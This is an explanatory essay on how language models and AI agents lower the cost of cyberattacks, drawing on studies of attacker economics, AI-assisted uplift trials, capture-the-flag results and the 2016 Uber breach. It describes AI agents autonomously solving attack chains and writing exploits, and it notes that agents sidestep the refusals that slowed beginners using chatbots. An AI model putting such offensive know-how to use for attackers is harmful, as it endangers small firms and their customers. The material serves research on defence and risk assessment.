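# How AI language models change the cost of cyberattacks and the burden on defenders

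## What kept most computer systems from being attacked before AI?

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into or disrupt a computer system without the owner's permission. Attackers steal customer records, lock up a company's files and demand money to unlock them, spy on governments, or damage systems. For most of the internet's history, this work took people who understood computers well. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now do part of it, because they can write software, search other people's software for mistakes and operate a computer. How much difference that makes depends on what was holding attackers back. Good defences were part of the reason, but much of the rest was that few people were capable of an attack and those people had other things to do.

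### A small company and its weak points

Tarn Cycles, an invented company with thirty employees, sells bicycle parts online. Its web shop runs on software from an outside maker. It keeps its customer records with a cloud provider, which rents out storage and computing over the internet, and it pays one person to look after its computers two days a week.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. One example would be a mistake in the shop software that lets a visitor read other customers' orders by sending in an oddly formed order. Another is a storage folder that somebody at Tarn left open to anyone who has its address. An *exploit* is the code or the actions that use a vulnerability to gain access or do damage, such as the oddly formed order in the first example. A flaw can sit in a product for years before anyone writes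 an exploit for it, and it does Tarn no harm until then.

Until the maker of the shop software learns of the flaw, no fix exists, and the flaw is called a *zero-day*. Once the maker finds out, it normally publishes a *patch*, a software change that removes the vulnerability, with a notice of what the patch is for. The flaw is then a *known vulnerability* (also called an N-day), and it stays dangerous at every company that has not installed the patch. Tarn's part-time administrator may take six weeks to install it, and during that time an attacker can use the announced flaw instead of having to find a new one.

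An attacker usually has to do more than get into the web shop. The *attack chain* is the sequence of steps from choosing a target to stealing data or causing damage. At Tarn, an attacker might pick the company, get into the shop, find a password there that also opens the bookkeeper's machine, use that machine to reach the customer records, copy them, and write to the owner asking for money. Spreading from the first compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation is called *lateral movement*. The steps require different kinds of knowledge, and an attacker who gets stuck halfway may gain little.

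Many attacks begin without exploiting a software flaw. If a bookkeeper uses the same password everywhere and another website leaks it, a stranger can log in as the bookkeeper. A user name and its password are called *credentials*, and large collections of stolen credentials circulate online.

An *AI agent* is a language model with software around it that lets it act, observe the result and continue without a person directing each step. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert review from the US National Academies, describes such systems as able to carry out multi-step tasks, use external tools and adapt to changing conditions. An attack chain is one such multi-step task. When a chatbot explains a step, a person still has to carry it out, but an agent can try the step itself and try something else if it fails.

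### Skill and ability

In 1998, seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes the claim as partly real and partly bravado. He notes that breaking into systems and doing damage required skill at the time. He contrasts L0pht with "script kiddies", a contemptuous term for people who ran hacking tools written by others and understood neither computers nor security.

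Skill here means knowing how to do something, and ability means being in a position to do it. Schneier argues that the two were the same for most of history and that computers separated them. A locksmith who can open a safe understands safes, but someone who downloads a finished exploit and points it at Tarn's web shop may get in without knowing why it worked.

A small number of experts could find unknown flaws and write tools to exploit them. Others could adapt those tools to new situations, and a much larger group could only run them unchanged. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the tools spread easily to people who didn't understand how they worked. Well before language models, then, people could carry out attacks they didn't have the skill to create. According to Schneier, the number of potential attackers grew once these tools became widespread, kept growing as the tools got better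 and easier to find, and is now growing dramatically with AI.

Older tools were limited, though, because an exploit works only against the flaw it was written for. If Tarn has installed the patch, the script kiddie is stuck. Otherwise, the script kiddie gets into the web shop but still has most of the attack chain to complete, with no tool to guide the next steps.

One reader commenting under the essay used this limit to dismiss the whole worry, arguing that having vastly more script kiddies makes no difference because a defence that keeps one out keeps them all out. That is correct when the tool is fixed and the system is patched. But with more people trying, companies with unpatched systems that nobody has tried to attack yet will be attacked sooner. The argument also assumes that an attacker can't change approach after a failure, which an AI agent can do.

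Schneier adds that learning a skill used to instil a professional ethic as well. Doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to bring down bridges, but both absorb ethical norms during their years of training. People who have the ability without the skill are often outsiders who aren't bound by these norms. This argument probably applies better to medicine than to hacking, which people can learn without a licence.

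### Buying the missing step

Well before language models, criminals who could not carry out a step of an attack themselves could also pay others for it. Some people specialised in breaking into company networks and selling the access. Ransomware developers let other criminals use their software, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, in return for a share of the takings. Others rented out botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, or sold stolen passwords in bulk.

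*Vape receipts help DOJ nab man who allegedly botnetted thousands of passwords* describes a 2021 US indictment that suggests how many stolen logins one supplier might handle. Prosecutors alleged that Glib Oleksandr Ivanov-Tolpintsev, a Ukrainian, used a botnet to guess people's passwords by brute force and sold them on a site called The Marketplace. He allegedly boasted of at least 2,000 logins a week and told one of the site's administrators that the total had passed 20,000.

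An attacker no longer had to know how to break into Tarn's systems, because somebody might be selling a login. Like ready-made tools, this market increased the number of people who could carry out an attack, but it did less to reduce the work involved. Whoever bought a Tarn login still had to use it, explore the system, work out which files mattered and negotiate with the owner. Each specialist involved also had to be paid, which made small victims less attractive.

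### Attacker scarcity

Many systems were vulnerable. The National Academies recount that in the late 1990s and early 2000s, organisations connected their computers to the internet faster than they learned to secure them. Security often came second because it was hard to quantify, while new capability was easy to measure and show off. Flaws that arise this way can last a long time.

Many computer systems escaped attack because no capable person was interested in them. *Offense at Scale*, a 2026 post by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, calls this *attacker scarcity*. Sophisticated attacks require rare expertise, and the shortage of experts limits how many targets any adversary can pursue at once. Irregular's example, a software company of 50 people much like Tarn, runs little risk of a targeted expert intrusion because experts have more valuable targets, not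 because of its defences. Large companies benefit too, because so few groups can sustain an operation against a well-defended network that the defenders can plan for a limited number of serious attempts.

Irregular is a security business that stands to gain if companies worry, and the post does not try to count the firms that scarcity has protected. But the underlying idea is fairly common among network defenders. In *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, a newsletter article for defenders, Sanabria (2026) explains it by the ratio of criminals to potential targets, which once made a company with nothing special to draw attention fairly unlikely to be hit.

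This is an odd protection to depend on, because Tarn did nothing to earn it, cannot check that it is still there, and could lose it without changing anything about its own computers. It was also never complete, since automated programs scan the internet for a particular flaw regardless of a company's size. Scarcity only kept away competent people prepared to spend a day or a week on Tarn.

### The Uber credentials

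Sanabria's main example is the 2016 breach of Uber, the ride-hailing company. Two hackers, Brandon Glover and Vasile Mereacre, hired a programmer to write a script that would test leaked credentials on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. According to Sanabria, the script found over 100,000 that worked. The pair listed the organisations these gave access to in a spreadsheet and sorted them by website popularity. Uber ranked first. They had time to use only one other set of credentials before their arrest, and left 99.997% of what they had found unused.

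The hackers who broke into Uber used stolen credentials to enter private code repositories on GitHub, found a key there to Uber's storage at Amazon Web Services, and downloaded the data, according to the facts Uber admitted in the Department of Justice's 2022 *Non-Prosecution Agreement*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Plead Guilty to Uber and Lynda.com Hacks* reports that they used a custom-built program to test leaked logins. Mat Henley, an Uber investigator, testified that employees had reused passwords exposed in earlier breaches elsewhere, Courthouse News reported.

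The count of 100,000 credentials is less well supported. It comes from Sanabria, and the Department of Justice's 2019 announcement of the guilty pleas, *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy*, gives no count. 100,000 credentials would also represent fewer than 100,000 companies, since the British data regulator found that the attackers had identified GitHub passwords for 12 Uber employees, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Slapped with £385K ICO Fine for Major Breach*. Some of the logins would not have given the attackers useful access. Mereacre told the court that the pair were "struck" when the Amazon key worked, because most companies change such keys regularly.

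"One other set" is probably too low as well. The Justice Department's announcement describes two victims in detail, Uber and the LinkedIn-owned training site Lynda.com, but mentions extortion demands to several companies, and Fortune (2022) quotes prosecutors as saying that the pair "were hacking and extorting other companies as well as Uber". This barely weakens Sanabria's point, because even if the pair had used a hundred of the logins, 99.9% would have gone unused.

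Why the two hackers stopped matters more, because the case is evidence of scarcity only if they ran short of time or people. Their guilty pleas cover October 2016 to January 2017. Uber had worked out who they were, and its representatives met both of them in person in the first week of that January. The hackers broke off contact with LinkedIn the same month. Prosecutors did not indict them until 2018, and then over Lynda.com, according to Engadget's *Uber and LinkedIn attackers plead guilty to hacking and extortion* (2019). So an arrest did not end the spree, and the two may have stopped because they were frightened.

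Still, a single victim took a lot of work. Mereacre testified, in a hearing that Courthouse News covered, that the pair started with no particular company in mind and copied their approach from hacks they had read about in online forums. They passed Uber's cloud credentials to someone the Department of Justice calls a "technically proficient hacker", who located the files holding 57 million user records. They wrote to Uber on November 14 and negotiated for three weeks before Uber made two payments of $50,000, on December 8 and December 14. In between, they were already emailing LinkedIn, which strung them along and never paid. "We expect a big payment as this was hard work for us," they told its representatives. A script had tested the logins in bulk, but people searched for the data and bargained with each company separately.

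The weakness was ordinary. In 2014, a hacker had accessed Uber's data with the same kind of key, which an employee had posted publicly by mistake. *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the appeals court opinion upholding the conviction of Uber's former security chief for covering up the 2016 breach, described it as the same type of breach on the same infrastructure, at a larger scale, and noted that the data was unencrypted. Uber's security team closed off the hackers' way in within hours of their first email. Uber had left this gap open despite its size and an ongoing federal investigation into its data security, so the firms further down the spreadsheet were probably no safer.

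A small group could sometimes get around the limit on labour when many victims relied on the same supplier. The Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* reports that Connor Moucka pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that compromised more than 165 organisations, which were customers of one cloud storage company. Attacking thousands of unrelated firms took more labour, because somebody had to work out how each one arranged its accounts and files.

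AI could increase the number of people able to attack by supplying the understanding that ready-made tools left out, so that someone like Glover or Mereacre would not need the proficient hacker. It could also increase the number of targets each attacker can handle by taking over the searching and bargaining that used up those weeks in 2016. Either change could happen without the other. A beginner who learns from a chatbot and then does everything by hand is one more attacker working at the old pace. If an experienced gang used a hundred agents, there would be no more attackers than before, but the gang might work through the whole spreadsheet and reach Tarn Cycles, whose safety had depended on being near the bottom.

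## How does cheaper skill change which attacks pay?

Even a gang with enough agents to reach Tarn Cycles would attack it only if the gang expected to make more money than the attack cost. Most possible victims wouldn't bring in that much. Cheaper skill lowers the cost, but by much more for some kinds of attack than for others.

### The value of an attack

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a short formula that they adapted from earlier work on ransomware:

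value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The formula applies to a competent criminal group that is short of both money and staff time and doesn't care whose money it takes. It doesn't fit spies or people who attack out of curiosity or conviction. Profit per victim is what remains after subtracting the cost of turning access into cash. Ransomware does well on this measure because nearly everyone wants their files back and criminals can get ready-made tools for running the extortion.

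The last term is mostly a fixed cost. Before attackers can find a flaw in a program, they have to work out how it functions, which takes about as long for a program with a thousand users as for one with a million. Popular programs are harder to break because more people have tested them, but the difficulty doesn't rise in proportion to the number of users. Carlini and colleagues compare an application with 10,000 users to one with 10 million. An exploit for the smaller one probably costs much less, but not a thousand times less, so the attacker goes after the larger one.

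Honest researchers have neglected small programs as well. Large projects may pay tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a report of a serious flaw, while a small project often has nobody to receive one. Easy flaws can remain in rarely used software because neither attackers nor researchers had a reason to look for them. A language model could change this by finding easy flaws for less than a person would charge, even if it is no better than human experts.

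Carlini and colleagues tried this on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, read the code and flagged 54 possible vulnerabilities. The researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them serious. They wrote to the developers, and one answered and fixed the problem. They judged that such attacks were not yet profitable at $270 for the run. Their statement that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software is now out of date. Mozilla has since credited Anthropic's Mythos Preview model with finding 271 bugs fixed in a single version of Firefox.

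### Breadth or depth

When skilled work was more expensive, attackers had to choose between spending weeks on one rich target, such as a bank, and running the same attack on millions of people for a little money from each. Carlini and colleagues write that attackers could almost never combine the two approaches, because tailoring each attack took hours of human work.

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley separated scalable attacks, whose cost hardly grows with the number of people attacked, from non-scalable ones, whose cost doubles when that number doubles. Phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to hand over passwords, is scalable in its crude form. Once the infrastructure is in place, ten million phishing emails cost hardly more than five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's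 report on Herley's presentation of the paper.

Herley's example was a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If it only broke even, it also cost $2,800. An attacker who spends an hour on each person, and values that hour at the minimum wage, can reach 386 people for the same amount. To do as well as the spammer, this attacker has to make about 900,000 times as much from each person approached.

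Better emails close only part of a gap that size. Herley cites an experiment in which personalised phishing succeeded 72% of the time and generic phishing 16%, a 4.5-fold difference. The attacker has to make up the rest by choosing people with far more to steal, since anyone else isn't worth the hour of work. That works only if a few people hold much of the value and the attacker can tell who they are.

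AI makes that hour of work much cheaper. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which studied phishing emails built from people's public social media posts, put the cost of generating each email at between $0.002 and $0.004, and called large-scale attacks "financially trivial". The cost is trivial compared with an hour's wage, but ordinary spam is cheaper still. Each email in the spam campaign Herley analysed earned $0.000008, and Herley calculated that personalising the emails would have paid only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each. An AI-written email costs at least a hundred times that limit.

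So AI does not make it worth writing a personal letter to everybody who gets spam. With the same 4.5-fold improvement, and leaving out the cost of collecting the personal details, each victim would have to be worth roughly 55 to 110 times as much as one in the spam campaign. For an attacker who spends an hour per person, the multiple is about 200,000. Plenty of people and small firms must fall between those two thresholds, and AI has made them worth a personal letter.

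Tailoring an attack to each victim can also increase what criminals earn after a break-in. Ordinary ransomware treats every machine alike because criminals don't have time to read each victim's email. Carlini and colleagues gave a model the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, and it identified one who was having an affair with a colleague, information a blackmailer could use. Running that search over the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars at the time.

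Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, expect broad attacks to also become deep as agents learn to study each compromised system and pick out what is most valuable there. This is a position paper, and the prediction rests more on economic reasoning than on observed attacks.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley argues that the textbook model of security can't describe the whole internet. The model assumes one attacker for each defender, and the defender has to block everything because the attacker will try everything. But with two billion people online, even two million criminals would be outnumbered a thousand to one. The model also doesn't explain why most people ignore most security advice and come to no harm.

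Herley's explanation is that criminals need to make a profit, so the average gain from an attempt, counting failures, must exceed the average cost, including the cost of choosing victims and getting the money out. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Herley and Dinei Florêncio, uses dogs' names as an example. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

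Choosing victims can use up an attacker's whole profit. Herley (2012) notes in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that attackers suffer from false positives, meaning people they attack who yield nothing. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable people as among the rest (1/20 divided by 1/10,000).

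Criminals who have a technically sound attack often can't tell whom to use it on, and they never contact most of the people it would work on. Picking those people out requires a very accurate test. Herley compares the problem with mammograms, which after decades of work come out positive about 14.5 times as often in women who have cancer as in women who don't.

Herley wrote this before language models, but the calculation depends directly on the price of an attempt. If an agent makes each attempt a hundred times cheaper, the attacker needs only one success in 2,000 attempts, and the sign has to be only five times as common among profitable people as among others. A test much less accurate than a mammogram would be enough. This may matter more to Tarn than any improvement in the attacks, because an attacker who can afford so many failures needs to know very little about Tarn in advance.

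Herley gives two further reasons why crime pays less than it seems to. One is that getting into an account is easier than getting money out of it. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so password thieves needed "mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule could be used for only one or two transfers. Part of this argument is out of date. Herley rated bank passwords as the best thing to steal from consumers and ransomware as only another possibility. Carlini and colleagues cite Bitcoin, which made illicit payments easier, as a technology that changed the economics of malicious software.

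Competition can also make mass attacks less profitable. These attacks are easy to notice, so they attract imitators as well as defenders, and when many criminals steal the same thing, its price falls. Herley saw signs of this in the market for hijacked computers. If AI brings in many new attackers, they may drive down the profit per victim.

### A break-even calculation

In a hypothetical example, 2% of a program's users would each pay $300 to an attacker who exploited a flaw in it, so the average user is worth $6 to the attacker. An exploit that costs $20,000 to develop would break even at about 3,333 users. If AI cuts that cost to $200, the exploit would break even at about 33 users.

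Now suppose each paying victim takes up $250 worth of somebody's time in answering messages, haggling and moving the money. The attacker then keeps $50 of each $300 payment, and the average user is worth $1 to the attacker.

| Cost of the exploit | Users needed with no labour per victim | Users needed with $250 of labour per paying victim |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | about 3,333 | 20,000 |
| $200 | about 33 | 200 |

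Suppose 500 companies use the same web shop software as Tarn. With the $20,000 exploit and no labour costs, an attacker who collected a total of $3,000 from ten paying companies would lose $17,000. With the $200 exploit, the attacker would make $2,800. Paying for labour would reduce that profit to $300. A free exploit would then add $200 to the profit, while halving the labour cost would add $1,250. If labour cost $300 per victim, the attacker couldn't make a profit even with a free exploit and a more widely used program.

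Collecting the money has become the constraint on attackers. In the Uber case, two people spent three weeks bargaining with one company. An attacker who uses AI to find flaws but still negotiates by hand gets much less of the benefit than one who also uses AI to negotiate.

The break-even figures are also averages. Among 33 users, the expected number of payers is less than one, so an attacker would need to exploit many such programs for their returns to approach the average. A person who needs a week to understand each program can't do that, but somebody running many agents might.

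The calculation assumes that the attacker needs a new exploit. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that cheaper flaw-finding doesn't directly make attackers more capable, because they switch to whichever route is cheapest. They cite Verizon's 2025 data breach report, in which attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases, abusing credentials in 22% and phishing in 16%. If the password of Tarn's bookkeeper is already on sale for a few dollars, a cheaper exploit makes Tarn no more attractive. A cheaper exploit does make a difference at companies that have closed the cheaper routes or whose passwords never leaked.

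### When errors matter

When an attempt costs almost nothing, an attacker can profit even if few attempts succeed. Criminals can tolerate a 10% failure rate that would make an accounting program useless. Carlini and colleagues reason that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. Zhuo and colleagues add that attackers already expect to fail repeatedly, so an agent doesn't need to be an expert hacker.

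This holds as long as a failure costs no more than the attempt itself. In the test on browser extensions, 35 of the 54 reports were wrong, and people had to check every one. Pesoli and colleagues have a formula for this, which they wrote for defenders but which works equally well for attackers:

cost per real flaw = (cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) ÷ number of reports that turn out to be real

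The $270 run cost about $14 for each of the 19 real flaws, not counting the checking. If each report took an hour to check at $50 an hour (an illustrative assumption), each real flaw would cost about $156. Carlini and colleagues expected the checking to cost almost nothing once models could do it themselves. By 2026 Anthropic had shown Mythos Preview developing exploits autonomously, so people may no longer need to do much of the checking.

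Failures hurt an attacker more when somebody notices them. Carlini and colleagues describe malicious software that spreads by writing to the victim's contacts. A contact who isn't fooled may warn the victim, and the attacker could then lose the compromised machine and whatever else it might have led to. If each message has a 5% chance of prompting such a warning, the chance that twenty messages raise no alarm is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. Clumsy use of a zero-day can set the attacker back even further, because the software's maker may find the flaw and release a patch that protects every other company that installs it.

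At the top of the exploit market, a broker called Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024. Pesoli and colleagues note that buyers pay such prices for exploits that work reliably and carry little risk of detection, so a cheap and erratic exploit is no substitute. At the bottom of the market, an attacker has less to lose. Tarn's part-time administrator might not notice twenty failed attempts, let alone work out what they had in common.

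### Estimating the combined effect

Carlini's formula describes one attacker's profit. To estimate what AI does to the total damage, one also has to know how many people attack and how often. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attempted such an estimate at SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing the risks of AI. They modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each, the expected yearly damage is the product of four factors:

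damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Because the factors multiply, the damage would roughly double if AI raised each of the four by 20% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.07).

The team first used incident data and expert review to estimate what each factor would be if AI gave attackers no real help. To estimate the chance of success, they divided the attack into steps and assumed that an attacker has to succeed at every step they included. They then estimated the *uplift*, the difference between what the same attacker achieves with AI and without it. Experts looked at test problems of increasing difficulty and estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve them. One set of problems consisted of *capture-the-flag challenges*, practice exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable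 system to retrieve a hidden token. The other used real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programs, which reward people for reporting them.

Each expert gave a best guess and a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew values from those ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible losses for each scenario.

With the AI systems available in October 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. It fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The estimators reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also attribute part of the fall to their method, because the estimates with AI sometimes had narrower ranges than those without it, which lowered the averages. When they assumed an AI that could solve every test problem, the estimated damage was higher than with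 the October 2025 systems.

No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which is surprising if AI mainly lets each attacker try more targets. The estimators attributed this partly to a greater risk of being caught and a lack of infrastructure for running more attacks.

However, most of those estimates came from a language model. Nine human experts, out of 43 invited, estimated the uplift for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible ones. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, they roughly agreed on the chances of success, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.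 The human experts also expected a much larger rise in total damage, in places more than ten times as large. The surprising result about attempts concerns the kind of quantity on which the two groups disagreed, so it is weak evidence against the argument from scale.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and suggest using the results only to compare risks and see whether they are rising or falling. Their estimates may be too high because they assumed that attackers could get around any safeguards on the AI and did not model defenders improving in response. But much stronger models have come out since October 2025, which could make the estimates too low.

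The comparison between small and large companies is the most relevant to Tarn. In the models, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small companies with ransomware but hardly changed the number targeting large ones. Irregular expects the same pattern as the cost per target falls.

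## Can a beginner with AI do what once took an expert?

SaferAI's figures depended on estimates of how much AI helps an attacker. Researchers can measure this more directly by giving AI to some beginners and not to others, then asking everyone to break into the same practice systems.

### RAND's trial

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a randomised controlled trial from RAND, an American research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a cybersecurity background. Half, chosen at random so that the two groups should otherwise be alike, could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and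 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The task was to complete three attack chains, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but chance could explain those differences too.

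AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mix of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. They advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer. At Tarn, an attacker who would once have given up on the web shop after ten minutes might now spend a whole evening on it.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down.

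### What an insignificant result can show

A difference is statistically insignificant when chance could fairly easily have produced one that large even if AI had no effect. But AI may still have had an effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the trial had 40 novices with AI and 40 without, and that 48% of the first group and 30% of the second finished the easiest chain. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by luck from one trial to the next, is

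√(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 40 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.107, or about 11 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +39 points. It includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes effects that would more than double the novices' completion rate. A trial of this size would fail to detect a true effect of 18 points about 60% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 110 novices in each group.

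The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is even weaker, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain estimates. Assuming four groups of 40 people, which roughly matches the trial's total size, the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains has a margin of error of about 30 points either way.

The near-total failure on the harder chains is more informative. If none of the roughly 78 people with AI had finished one, the true success rate for people like them would probably be below 4%. That is good evidence that 2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into experts. AI could still have slightly raised a tiny chance of success, and if thousands of beginners are trying, a 2% success rate is enough to cause harm.

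### The same challenges with an agent

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results from when RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, whereas the human participants had been given eight hours. All the challenges together cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process hung.

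RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves instead of recruiting beginners, and they already knew that the challenges could be solved, so this was not a second trial. One model also found and used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money, so at least one result probably looks better than it would have from a clean start. RAND treats this as a danger in itself, since a company that doesn't fully clean up after a break-in may make the next one cheaper. Still, none of this comes close to explaining the change from near-total failure in eight hours to success in less than one.

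Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. For a known vulnerability, they no longer need someone else's finished exploit, because an agent can write and run one on request. A six-week delay in installing a patch, like Tarn's, used to be dangerous mainly if someone had shared a tool for exploiting that flaw. The remaining barrier for a beginner is installing the agent, and a chatbot can help with that.

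Anthropic gives a similar account of its more powerful Mythos Preview model. Engineers there with no formal security training asked it to find a serious kind of vulnerability overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. But software engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners, and Anthropic does not say how often such attempts failed.

Trials with human participants take months, and this one was already out of date when RAND published it in May 2026, a month after the date it gives for the capabilities in the follow-up. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who run such studies, lists standard sets of tasks and versioned testing systems among the emerging remedies. A 2025 biology laboratory trial that found no statistically significant effect had the same problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reread its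 transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice, while models from 2026 did better.

### Better models or freedom to act?

RAND changed two things at once: the models were newer, and they worked as an agent that acts instead of a chatbot that advises.

A university hacking competition allows the two changes to be examined separately. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 of the 95 competitors a chat assistant with three Claude models, and ran four autonomous agents on the same 17 challenges using the same models. The challenges were new, so the models could not have seen the solutions in training. The best agent would have come second after running for about four hours, at a cost of $95 in model fees, while the human competitors had 24 hours.

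Each agent combined a model with a different piece of software for planning and using tools. Out of 17 challenges, the combinations solved:

| Agent software | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| First research agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Second research agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The weakest model in the best software solved three challenges, as did the best model in the weakest software. These results suggest that an agent needs both a strong model and software that lets the model use its abilities. The weaker research agents restricted the model to a fixed set of tools, while the stronger ones could install whatever they needed. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) argues that turning a model into an agent makes more difference than moving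 to the next generation of models.

The chat logs help explain why people with the same models did worse than the best agents. Most players said before the competition that they wanted to understand a command before running it. But during the competition, they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions, and the median time between the assistant suggesting a command and the player replying with the output was 23 seconds. The challenge designer, who reviewed some of the logs, thought players were serving as an interface between the AI and the computer, a role that agents don't need a person to fill.

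### Beginners catching up

If AI supplies knowledge that experts already have, beginners should gain more from it. Researchers call this *skill-levelling*. The best evidence for it in hacking comes from reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs each to analyse, with AI help on one chosen at random. The team scored each written explanation and divided the score by the time it took.

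With AI, novices understood programs almost twice as fast, at 0.07 points per minute instead of 0.04. Experts gained little, and the models' false statements, called hallucinations, sometimes misled them about vulnerabilities. The novices' rate with AI did not differ significantly from the experts'. With groups this small, that doesn't prove the two were equal, for the same reason that RAND's result doesn't prove AI was useless. The study also used models from 2024, and participants only had to explain how an attack would work.

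Student competitions show a similar change on a much larger scale. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed six years of picoCTF, a competition run by Carnegie Mellon University that drew 14,286 people in 2026. In 2021, 2023 and 2024, between 20% and 26% of active first-time participants solved at least one hard challenge. In 2026 nearly half did, and the top fifty teams tied by solving every challenge. The median time before somebody first solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to five in 2026. The organisers could not see which tools people used, so AI is only the most likely explanation, but such a sudden change is hard to explain otherwise.

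### Experts directing the AI

Other results suggest that experts get more out of AI because they know what to ask for. In Tang's competition, players with more AI experience succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. The more experienced players told the assistant what they had already noticed and tried. Weaker players often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution, then asked again when it failed. Repeating the request worked only 13% of the time.

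Experience with AI partly made up for inexperience in hacking. About 64% of the players who knew AI well but hacking poorly earned middling or high scores, while 85% of those who knew neither solved at most one challenge. But Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had solved with AI. Somebody who has solved ten of them has also practised hacking, so these players were not complete beginners.

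Refusals also mainly affected beginners. People with little AI experience made up just over half of the participants, but 91% of refusals and similar safety blocks occurred in their chats. The autonomous agents, which wrote their own prompts, did not have the same problem. If this pattern holds outside competitions, refusals slow down a beginner who uses a chatbot more than one who uses an agent. It may not hold, because real attacks lack the legitimate setting of a competition.

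The training company Hack The Box compared 120 AI-assisted teams with 958 human-only teams in a 72-hour competition in November 2025. People supervised the AI in the assisted teams. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* gives these ratios of AI-assisted to human-only performance:

| Teams compared | Share of challenges solved | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
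| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

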